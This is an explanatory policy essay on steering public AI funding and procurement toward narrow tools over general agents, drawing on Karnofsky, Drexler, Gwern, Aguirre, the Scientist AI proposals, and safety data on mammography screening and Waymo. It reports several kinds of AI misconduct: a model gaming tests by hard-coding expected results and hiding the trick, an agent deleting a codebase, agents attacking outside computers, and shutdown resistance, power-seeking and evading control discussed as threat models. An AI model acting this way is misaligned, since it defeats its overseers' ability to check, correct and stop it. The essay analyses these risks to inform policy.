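# Should governments steer AI development toward narrow tools rather than general agents?

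## What separates a narrow tool from a general agent?

Governments spend money on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by funding research and by buying systems for their own offices, hospitals and police forces, which is called procurement. In both cases, somebody has to choose what kind of system to pay for. A police force that wants help searching its case files can buy a program that does only that, or subscribe to an all-purpose assistant that also drafts letters and writes software and, with the right permissions, sends the letters and runs the software. Some researchers and campaigners want public bodies to lean toward AI that does one kind of task, that people can check, and that leaves the decisions to people. Steering means using public funding and procurement to change the kinds of technology that companies and laboratories build.

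*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper that draws its lessons from policing, proposes a rule of "technological parsimony". Under this rule, an agency should prefer a narrow tool when one could do the job and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available. If no narrow tool would do, the agency should record its reasons before adopting a general-purpose system. The rule is harder to follow because people disagree about what a narrow tool is, partly because the phrase conflates two separate distinctions.

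### Scope, action and skill

Whether an AI system is narrow or general depends on how many kinds of task it can do. The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes narrow AI as AI that developers train for one task or a small family of tasks and must retrain for anything new. A chess program may find moves that no human foresaw, but it can only play chess. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do tasks in many domains, including some tasks that its developers never trained it for.

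The difference between a tool and an agent is who acts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the distinction in 2012 in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, part of a critique of a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Both kinds of program first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. A tool then shows that action to the user, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. The difference can be a single step at the end of the program, but it can still matter a great deal. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares a financial adviser program that recommends trades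 with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars.

(A warning about vocabulary: engineers also use "tool" for the software that an agent operates. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article, what separates an agentic system from an ordinary chatbot is direct access to "tools" such as browsers, file systems and outside services. An AI system with a lot of tools is therefore, confusingly, less of a tool.)

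Systems range from pure tools to pure agents according to their autonomy, meaning how much they do without a person directing or approving each step. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide this range into six levels, adapting the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In its example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI, and only the user's role varies, while the model, its software and the request stay the same. When the user is an operator, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search queries or completes lines of code. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the research itself, and checks its references and direction with the user along the way. If Feng and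 colleagues are right that autonomy is a design decision, a government agency can specify the level it wants when it orders a system.

"Autonomy" also has an older sense. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes the standard AI textbook by Russell and Norvig, in which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own observations and learning. A lawnmower that follows a fixed pattern has little autonomy in that sense, even if nobody is supervising it. The supervision sense is more useful for public spending because it shows whether a person approved the action.

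Scope and autonomy can vary independently, but documents written for governments often treat them as one. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) lists "broad generality" among the key characteristics of an agentic system, yet its practical tip is to classify a system as agentic if it acts independently in an environment. A robot lawnmower would count as agentic under that tip, even though it lacks broad generality. *Mind The Gap* (2026) finds a related confusion in the guiding principles of the G7 group of rich democracies, which single out "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems" for scrutiny. That wording covers powerful models, but much of an agent's autonomy comes from the scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that gives it memory, access to other programs and repeated turns.

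Capability, meaning how well a system does its tasks, is a third dimension. A small language model can be general and still bad at nearly everything. Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually described as "human-level AI", as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he argues that the most acute dangers arise from that combination.

### Placing five systems

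Aguirre also gives rough tests. Autonomy is strong if a system can perform many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Generality is strong if the system has wide scope, does things it was not specifically trained for, and can learn new tasks. Intelligence, here called capability, is strong if the system matches human experts at what it does best.

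The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses the same three dimensions to classify AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold), a robotic lawnmower, and a hypothetical self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. Aguirre's tests make it possible to add a leading chat model that only answers questions and a coding agent that writes, runs and changes software by itself.

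| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability | Under a preference for narrow tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High | Favoured |
| Robot lawnmower | High | Low | Low | Acceptable, with little at stake |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High | Unclear |
| Chat model that only answers | Low, as sold | High | High | Unclear |
| Coding agent | High | High | High | Disfavoured |

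AlphaFold is a clear example of a narrow tool. It does one thing extremely well, and a scientist decides what to do with the result. A coding agent is at the general end, despite its name, because it usually runs on a general model and can write and run programs that reach almost anything a computer controls. But Aguirre counts a coding assistant as a tool if it only suggests lines for a programmer to accept.

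This disfavoured kind of AI spread quickly. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that general AI "generally does not take actions on its own". As of late 2026, general agents operate browsers and whole computers, often with access to their owners' private files and email, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Bengio and colleagues describe agents that earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running, and models that are increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Leading developers use their most advanced models across the organisation, including to develop new models and automate safety testing. These agents can be unreliable, and fraudsters can hijack them. In July 2025 an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase.

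The self-driving car and the chat model are harder to place, because the car is narrow but acts alone, and the chat model is a tool with a broad range of uses. Bengio and colleagues consider the car's risk of escaping human control negligible, since it can only drive. Their judgement covers only that kind of harm, and a car that stays within its domain can still run someone over. Someone who mainly fears an AI system that people can no longer stop has little reason to object to the car, but someone who wants a person to approve every consequential action has to object.

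The chat model is the opposite case, since it can discuss anything but takes no action itself. It can still affect the world through the people it talks to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system's possible impact from E.0 to E.5, and they include a category for systems that influence the world only through human intermediaries. A system with comprehensive sway in that category scores E.4, the same as one with intermediate direct impact on the physical world. They acknowledge that the ratings are rough, but it seems right that an adviser whom everybody obeys has a good deal of power.

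Another problem for the chat model is that Aguirre's tests also consider what a system could be modified to do. Autonomy is strong if someone could *easily make* the system act, and a system counts as "passive" only if its ability to act is very limited "even under modest modification". A leading chat model in 2026 probably fails that second test, since turning it into an agent often takes only a scaffold. The product looks like a tool, but the model inside it already has most of what an agent needs.

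Aguirre's plan imposes the strictest legal liability on systems that combine all three properties. If one is missing, the developer faces only ordinary liability. That would apply to a self-driving car and to a capable general system that really is passive. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he adds that systems with two of the three properties carry more risk and will take major efforts to manage. A funding agency still has to decide whether narrowness or human decision-making matters more when it can't have both, and the answer depends on which harm it is trying to avoid.

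### Defining a tool as "AI that we can control"

Some campaigners avoid these difficulties by defining a tool by the result they want. The MIT physicist Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, defines tool AI as "AI that we can control" and that is useful for particular purposes. This definition doesn't depend on how many tasks a system can do or on who acts. It includes autonomous driving and also today's military AI, on the grounds that military leaders don't want to lose control of their technology.

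One commenter on the post objected that most people who hear "tool AI" will think of something like a hammer, which does nothing by itself, whereas Tegmark's definition would include agents that operate independently as long as someone could control them in some unspecified sense. To this commenter, the proposal seemed to rebrand what the field already called safe, aligned or controllable AI. Another asked how the policy would treat o1-preview, a reasoning model from OpenAI. This commenter didn't see how anyone could give a confident quantitative guarantee for it, so thought the policy might ban it, but also doubted that it could be called a tool.

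These complaints rest on a fair charge of circularity. If "controllable" is part of the meaning of "tool", then tools are controllable by definition. No accident could count against the claim, because the system involved would not count as a tool. A government that funds "tools" to get controllable AI has assumed that the systems it funds are controllable, which is what it needed to find out.

Tegmark replied by putting the burden of proof on the developer. A company would have to demonstrate control with numbers, much as a drug company must quantify benefits and side effects for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and could not release the product without that guarantee. This is a coherent rule for a licensing authority, and it avoids circularity if there is an independent way to produce the numbers. There currently isn't one for the most advanced general models. Bengio and colleagues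 write that present methods cannot give strong assurances about how such systems will behave. Tegmark's standard might therefore work as a way to block their release until the science improves. It is much less help to an official who must choose between two bids and has no accepted way to measure how controllable either system is.

Aguirre's version is more specific. He uses "strictly controllable" to mean that people remain centrally involved and don't delegate key decisions, and that a guarantee limits what a system can do wherever it acts alone. A guarantee is a probability of failure plus a reason to believe that figure. An official can at least check from a design whether people keep the key decisions. But the category is still broad enough that Aguirre's table of terms includes "competent but narrow and controllable agents" among its examples of tool AI.

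The terms are better defined by features that people can observe before they know whether a system is safe. A narrow system is competent in one domain or at one kind of task. A tool produces outputs for a person, who decides what to do with them. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, and a general agent is high in both autonomy and generality. These definitions allow for dangerous tools and harmless agents, so evidence can count against the claim that tools are safer.

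### How steering differs from a licence or a ban

Research funding acts early, by influencing what scientists attempt. Aguirre wants the US government to run an "Apollo project" for controllable and secure systems instead of a "Manhattan project" toward AGI. It would include work on mathematical proofs that a system has a given feature, such as an off-switch, and a national programme of investment in AI for science. People who don't share his fears can also support a broader research portfolio. In *The myth of the monolith*, Kerry and Mishra (2025) argue on grounds of industrial strategy that national AI plans should support many types of model, because an agenda centred on large language models can crowd out investment in fields such as computer vision, robotics and scientific machine learning.

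Procurement takes effect later, by influencing what companies can sell. Under a rule like technological parsimony, suppliers know that an agency will consider narrow products first and will have to justify buying anything broader.

Neither lever forbids anything, so a company can still build a general agent with private money for private customers. Tegmark's FDA model would require a licence, which means nobody could release a system until a regulator was satisfied. Aguirre's regulatory plan is stricter and has several tiers. Developers of systems that are strong in two of the three properties would have to register before training and pass independent audits before release. Developers of systems strong in all three would need approval before training. The plan prohibits systems above a fixed limit on computing power (10^27 arithmetic operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use) until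 an international agreement lifts the cap. Aguirre also wants public investment in tools. A government that adopted only the investment would have a much milder policy, and its effect would depend on how much developers care about public money.

The milder policy can also work with rougher definitions. Aguirre says that for prohibited development the definitions should be as crisp as possible. A mistake at that boundary outlaws a useful product or lets a dangerous one through. If a procurement office misjudges a self-driving shuttle or a question-answering service, the result is usually one poor purchase, which the office can correct in the next contract. The office still needs a definition it can apply to bids, because a losing bidder will want to know why its product didn't count as narrow.

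## Why might tools be safer, and would they stay tools?

In 2012 Karnofsky argued for building advanced AI as a tool, which he thought was an easier option than building an agent and giving it good goals. The people he was responding to had assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he points out that Google Maps can misjudge the traffic, but there is no reason to expect it to trick the driver, because nothing in the program favours getting the driver onto a particular road. He considers it a category error to say that such a program "wants" something. He expected the same to be true of far more capable software, since programmers can usually leave out the step that carries out a plan. A general system of this kind might also help researchers work out how to build safe agents.

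The engineer Drexler (2019) objected to the same assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Studies of advanced AI had pictured it as a single rational mind, whereas real AI systems come out of research and development and perform tasks. In slides for a talk that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler argued that AI can gradually automate research and development because it is a collection of tasks. Automated research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, until there is a service for nearly any task, including developing new services. A society could then have general intelligence as a very large catalogue of services, without a general agent.

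Aguirre wants powerful tools as well as limits on AGI. In *Keep the Future Human*, he suggests combining AI components and ordinary software into larger systems that people can monitor. Some of the components might be black boxes, but none would come close to AGI by itself. He doesn't claim that tools are harmless, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would answer questions on almost any subject with probabilities and do nothing else. Scientist AI would be about as general as a system can be, so a government could fund any number of Drexler's bounded services without getting closer to building it. Both proposals are meant to avoid the dangers of general agents, but Drexler's relies on limiting the scope of each service, while Scientist AI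 relies on limiting the system to answering questions.

### Where the safety is supposed to come from

The simplest way to make an AI system safer is to limit what it can do. Bengio and colleagues call the actions available to a system its affordances, and give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. A program that only retrieves documents from a police archive is in nearly the same position, because it can mislead an officer but cannot make an arrest itself.

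This protection weakens when many people follow the same advice. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, notes that Google Maps and Waze change the traffic they report on, because so many drivers take the suggested route. Side streets fill with cars even though each driver is free to ignore the route, and people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly accuse the apps of making driving worse.

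A narrow system also gives testers less to cover. A chess program has to handle only chess positions, while a chat model has to handle any text a user types. Narrow systems also have less knowledge to plan with, which is why a self-driving car is so unlikely to escape human control. Scientist AI gets none of this benefit, and narrow systems keep it only while people use them for what they were built to do. Gwern warns that data from routine use contain few examples of the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them, so a model trained on such data can behave bizarrely the first time it encounters an unusual case.

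The information that Karnofsky's tool displays helps only if the user can judge it. In Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the human partners mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. A person who can't judge the suggestions adds delay and error. A doctor who has examined the patient is in a much better position to judge a program's suggestions, because she knows things the program doesn't. The value of human approval therefore depends on who is approving and how much time they have, which a label like "human in the loop" doesn't specify.

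The fourth protection, which matters most for catastrophic risk, is the absence of long-run goals. A system can reach almost any lasting goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources. A capable agent with such a goal therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and gain power, even if nobody programmed it to care about either. A system that answers one question and carries nothing over to the next has no lasting goal to protect. Drexler thinks that even agents can be fairly safe in this respect if their goals are limited in time and scope. For example, an agent whose only goal is to translate a document by this afternoon gains nothing from still running next year.

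Unfortunately this is also the hardest protection to check. An agency can list a system's permissions, but it can't tell from inspecting a neural network whether training has produced a goal. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers won't get docile tools just because they want them. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code, and users reported that it hid the trick in other files. Neither the company nor the users had asked for this, but training had rewarded passing the tests, and cheating was a way to pass them. The example counts against assuming that a system will have only the aims its makers chose, though it doesn't establish that the model had any long-run goal.

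### A general system without goals

Scientist AI is the most detailed attempt to deal with this problem at its source. The design has one part that generates possible explanations of the data and another that answers questions. The second part takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct, averaged over all the explanations, with more weight on those that are simple and fit the data well. Suppose two explanations fit equally well and only one implies that a drug is harmful. An ordinary neural network may learn either one and give a confident answer, while Scientist AI should report a substantial risk of harm.

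Scientist AI's designers try to keep goals out of the system in two places, starting with the data. A language model learns by predicting how human text continues, so it learns to imitate people, who have goals such as staying alive. Scientist AI would instead treat most text as evidence that somebody said something. The sentence "AI will never surpass humans" would enter the data as "someone wrote that AI will never surpass humans", and the system would separately estimate whether the claim is true.

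*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that the training signal never reward a prediction for what happens after people use it. For example, an election forecaster could improve its record by publishing forecasts that sway voters. If training scores the forecaster only on a fixed set of past data, swaying voters does not improve its score.

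The predictor can still be useful to systems that act. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), ordinary software around the predictor proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and the software installs the patch only if the estimates stay within limits that people set beforehand. The 2026 design applies a similar test to the predictor's own answers. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a threshold, compared with saying nothing. (The log-odds of an event with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 is an increase of about 0.7.)

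Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much of the specified harm even with this filter in place. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers stray from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training:

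Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous, and training can multiply that share by at most a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof is short because all the difficulty is in showing that the share and the multiplier are small.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and the harm requires 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users. If a random predictor had a 1 per cent chance of making each error, independently of the others, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^-20,000. But errors in neural networks are often not independent. A single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise growing emotional dependence, could produce thousands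 of these errors. According to the paper, the theorem doesn't assume independence and the figure is only illustrative. That is fair, but it means the figure gives little support to the claim that R is small. Nobody can currently compute R or C for a real system. Experiments could refute the claim by finding many dangerous predictors, but they couldn't establish it.

So far, this research programme has a clear theory but no product that anyone can buy. The 2026 paper lists requirements for relabelling the data but gives no finished method, and it leaves most of the testing to future work. Its guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. This work seems to justify funding more research, but not the belief that safe general tools already exist.

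### Changing the order

People can support steering toward tools without giving up general agents for good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. Even if people will eventually build very capable agents, already having reliable ways to check those agents could matter a lot.

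Bengio and colleagues accept that others may build dangerous agents anyway, so part of their plan is to use Scientist AI as a guardrail on those agents. Since nobody knows how much time there is, they propose working on a quick version and a slow version in parallel. The quick version fine-tunes an existing model to estimate the risks of a request. The slow version trains a new kind of system from scratch, which should avoid the tendencies that existing models acquire from imitation and reward.

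However, some tools can also help the agents they are supposed to protect against. A future agent could consult a forecasting or planning model just as a person can. If the agent would otherwise plan worse than a person, it gains more from the planning model than people do. On this view, after a decade of excellent general-purpose tools, the first badly behaved agent could use those tools to do things it couldn't do alone. One could even conclude that weak agents should be developed early, before the tools get too good.

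That conclusion seems too strong, because the tools also help people defend themselves. But the objection does show that "fund tools" is too coarse a rule if the order in which they arrive matters. A general planner would help a rogue agent evade control a great deal, while a system that predicts protein structures would help it fairly little (though it may matter for biological risks). Methods for proving that an off-switch works mostly help the people holding the switch. If the purpose is to get protection first, public money should strongly favour these methods over the general planner, even though both are tools.

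### What does waiting cost?

*Keep the Future Human* argues that there is an "enormous asymmetric benefit in waiting". If AGI turns out to offer something that tools can't, people can build it later, once they know how to do it safely, and "almost everyone" will still enjoy the benefits. If they rush and lose control, they may not get a second chance. Aguirre also expects tools to deliver most of what people want in the meantime. In medicine, for example, better instruments would make existing biologists and chemists more productive.

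He admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". Someone with a fatal illness today is not among the "almost everyone" who can collect the benefits in twenty years. Slower growth also harms people, especially in poor countries, where income pays for clean water and basic health care. If general agents would add one percentage point to yearly growth, going without them for ten years would leave the economy roughly 10 per cent smaller than it would be with them.

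A rough calculation can show how large a reduction in risk would justify delaying general agents. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. Suppose general agents would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and relying on tools delays this by ten years. Over that decade, 60 million people would die whom the agents would have saved. Counting only people alive now, waiting still saves more lives if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). If the agents would have prevented every death, the threshold is 7.5 points.

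Aguirre's asymmetry is real, but the case for waiting still depends on the probability of catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10 per cent. Waiting looks right at those odds if it removes most of the danger, but it looks like a terrible mistake to somebody who puts the danger at one in a thousand. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, since they would lose everything to extinction and little to a delay. Counting years of life instead of lives also changes the comparison, because many of the people who die each year are old.

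The delay is smaller than this calculation assumes because tools would capture part of the benefit. Also, much of the time between a promising molecule and an approved drug is spent on trials in patients, which an agent can't shorten much by thinking faster.

A preference in grants and contracts is also far weaker than the ban Aguirre wants, so it would delay less and protect less. But it could still cause delay without protecting anyone. A government could keep useful agents out of its own hospitals while private laboratories, at home and abroad, carried on as before. Patients in those hospitals would wait longer for the benefits, and nobody would be safer. Whether steering is worth the delay depends on whether it changes what developers build, and the most serious objection to tool AI is that steering won't change that.

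### Why a tool may not stay a tool

Gwern's economic argument starts from what customers want. People use Google Maps to get somewhere, so a car that drives them there is better than directions. Requiring a person to approve each step also limits speed. If human review takes a fraction h of the total time, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/h. For example, if staff account for half of a trading firm's delay, faster software can at most double its speed. As the software improves, human review takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so the pressure to remove the person grows.

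This argument is hard to answer in high-speed trading, where a moment's hesitation loses the trade. It is weaker for decisions about child custody or planning applications, where people may want a person to decide even if that is slower. Public bodies make many such decisions, but they are short of staff, and review takes time and adds to salary costs.

The second, less familiar half of Gwern's case is that agents will also be more *intelligent*, because a system that can choose its actions can choose what to learn from. For example, a learner might have to find a hidden point on a line from 0 to 1, where everything to the left of the point is blue and everything to the right is red. If it sees the colours of random places, it needs on the order of 1,000 examples to locate the point to within a thousandth. If it can choose where to look, it can check the middle of the line, then the middle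 of the half that contains the point, and so on, and it needs about ten. For a tolerated error of ε, choosing where to look reduces the number of examples from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

Real systems have shown similar gains. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which took it to about professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained. Gwern adds a short proof that agents can't lose this contest. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it does whatever the tool does, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. (He notes a condition: the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless.)

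The proof concerns the best possible systems and doesn't show which kind is cheaper or safer. The learning argument has a bigger gap, because Gwern uses "action" very broadly, to include a network choosing which part of a sentence to concentrate on or a training program choosing its next batch of examples. Chat models do the first of these all the time, and it doesn't let them send an email. AlphaGo learned by acting, but only on a simulated board, and Aguirre lists it among the least problematic AI systems, as "capable but narrow and very controllable". A developer can therefore use a good deal of agency in training and still deliver something that only advises. Bengio and his colleagues can't make this reply, because they think that rewarding a system for outcomes during training gives it hidden goals. They have to show that their predictor can become highly capable without that kind of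 reward.

In *Tools want to become agents*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a very capable tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources at hand. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most powerful of them. For a great many goals, then, the best plan will be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues the goal, and the smarter the tool, the better this plan becomes. The plan doesn't have to say so openly. It could be a long list of reasonable steps that together lead people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it suggests.

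Commenters replied that one can ask for a finite task and have the program stop. But the program could still suggest a plan that turns it into an agent, and then stop. A better reply is that the user can read the plan and refuse it, as Karnofsky intended. That works against an open proposal but much less well against the long list. One defender of the argument conceded that it was certainly true in a toy example, and that the real question was how far the example generalises.

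People worked out for themselves how to turn a general model into an agent. A scaffold only has to prompt the model for the next step toward a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and prompt it again. Bengio and colleagues say a user could "intentionally or inadvertently" make an agent out of Scientist AI this way. They propose having another copy of the system screen dangerous requests, and say that laws and treaties would also be necessary. The 2026 paper on the design states that its guarantees don't rule out using the predictor inside an agent, and leaves the safety of such agents for later work.

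This is a serious problem for the claim that a general tool is safe because it doesn't act. The claim may be true of the model as its makers deliver it, but anyone who can query it freely can build an agent by repeatedly asking for the next step in a plan and carrying it out. This wouldn't work with a narrow tool such as a protein-folding program, which can't plan how to make money, for example.

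### Could tools do most of the work anyway?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build agents and that agents are useful, but he disagrees with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from. Training a large model takes an enormous number of small adjustments, too many to make if the system has to act in the world and wait for a result each time. Predicting existing text gives a result immediately. In 2023 Barak described systems such as GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift", a predictor that accounted for 99.9 per cent of the computation, with a light adapter that turned it into a chatbot. A share-trading agent would use the same predictor with a different adapter.

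If this is right, a country can invest in predictors without settling for second-rate science. However, the figure is probably out of date, because developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct or successful result. The reasoning models that appeared from 2024 onwards owe much of their skill to it. Much of that training uses mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark quickly, which avoids the delay Barak had in mind. Barak's view also poses a problem for supporters of tool AI, because if most of an agent is a predictor, public money for better general predictors also funds most of an agent.

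Drexler replies to Gwern that several systems could propose plans, others could compete to find flaws in them, and people could choose. The critics would keep no memory of earlier rounds, which would make it harder for the systems to collude. Developers could train advisers to predict how well a plan would turn out if adopted, but not reward them for getting it adopted, because that would teach them to persuade. People could set the aims of a research process and monitor its safety without approving every step or taking part in its fastest cycles, so the limit on speed that Gwern describes would apply mainly when results are put to use in the world.

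It's an attractive picture, and parts of it resemble ordinary software engineering, but it moves the difficulty to whatever joins the services together. If an agency buys twenty narrow services and a program that selects and runs them without supervision, the combined system is a general agent. A catalogue of services also suits a laboratory that knows what it wants to make, but someone who just wants more money in the bank, with as little supervision as possible, would still prefer an agent.

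Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. In 2023 he acknowledged that large language models had turned out differently, since a single model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this weakened, but did not defeat, his argument that general systems would be more complicated to build. He expected people to develop general agents even though he saw little need for them, and he still thought one general model could be adapted to many bounded jobs.

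### What the spread of agents has settled

Early in 2023, hobbyists tried to turn OpenAI's GPT-4 into an agent with simple scaffolds such as AutoGPT, but the results were clumsy. The large companies then took up the idea, and general agents are now ordinary products. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* collects company announcements from 2025: OpenAI's chief executive predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year, Microsoft built its developer conference around an "age of AI agents", and Google demonstrated agents that learn a task after seeing it once.

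Karnofsky thought that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI would work, because nearly all software worked that way. For a few years chat models fitted that picture. Once the models were good enough, companies quickly and deliberately added the execution step because customers and investors wanted it, as Gwern had forecast they would. A plan for tool AI that relies on developers voluntarily leaving that step out has already failed.

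The commercial success of agents is weak evidence that their benefits exceed their risks, because a firm that sells an agent collects the revenue while much of the harm from a serious accident would fall on other people. Sales figures also don't show what tools could have achieved with the same investment.

Gwern's claim about intelligence remains partly open. Reinforcement learning has clearly made models better at reasoning, as he predicted. But it has improved models that only answer questions as well as those that act, and the same trained model is often used in both kinds of product. The model still can't send emails unless somebody gives it the necessary permissions, and an agency that buys the system can refuse to.

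## Are narrow systems safer in practice?

Developers have already given many general models permissions that a cautious agency would refuse, and in 2026 some of these agents broke into other organisations' computers. Narrow systems have a longer history, with some excellent results and some expensive failures. Which kind of system is safer depends on the kind of harm.

An accident is harm that a system causes by mistake while people use it for its intended purpose, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist. Misuse is harm that a user intends, and the system may be working perfectly. Loss of control means that a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't readily stop or correct it. These categories can overlap. An agent that misreads its instructions and attacks a stranger's server has caused an accident, but if it also falsifies the record of what it did,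 people are partway to losing control of it.

### Narrow systems with good records

Medicine offers some of the best evidence, because researchers can test a new method in a randomised trial. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this double reading with AI-supported reading in a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other. In the AI group, a program determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

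The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and found before the next round, or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. But the trial was designed to show only that the rate with AI was no more than 20 per cent higher, and the interval's upper limit of 18 per cent is within that margin. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer correctly received a negative result. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, according to a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

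This program is slightly more than a tool. A radiologist still looks at every examination, but the program saves work by deciding which ones get only one reader.

People delegate far more to driverless cars. Alphabet's taxi company Waymo publishes its crash rates, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury, about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

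A company's figures about its own product deserve some suspicion. The human injury rate is adjusted upward because drivers don't report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. Deaths are too rare to compare yet. There is a little more than one death per 100 million miles on American roads, so at the human rate Waymo's cars would have been involved in only about three deaths.

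*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an outside study of Waymo's crashes, done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), though it relied on Waymo for the mileage. The researchers read descriptions of driverless crashes and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but a rate 4 per cent higher than the human one in Austin, where the sample was small.

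These results show that a narrow system can be safer than the human practice it replaces, even when it acts alone. They don't show that narrow AI is safer than general AI, because none of the comparisons included a general model. They do suggest that a narrow job has an advantage, because people can count the mistakes. A screening programme involves thousands of similar images, and follow-up later shows which women had cancer. A taxi fleet repeats similar journeys often enough for even uncommon crashes to show up in the statistics.

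### Narrow systems that failed

A narrow system can still be bad at its job. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver, and showed only 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for. Autoware.Universe is just as narrow as Waymo's system, so an official who bought driverless shuttles because they were narrow could get either one.

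Waymo's good average also hides a weakness in how its cars handle school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. Waymo updated the software on more than 3,000 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

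A human driver who ignores a school bus is one bad driver. A fleet shares its software, so the same blind spot can turn up in thousands of cars at once. (The reverse is also true, since a fix that works will correct all of them.)

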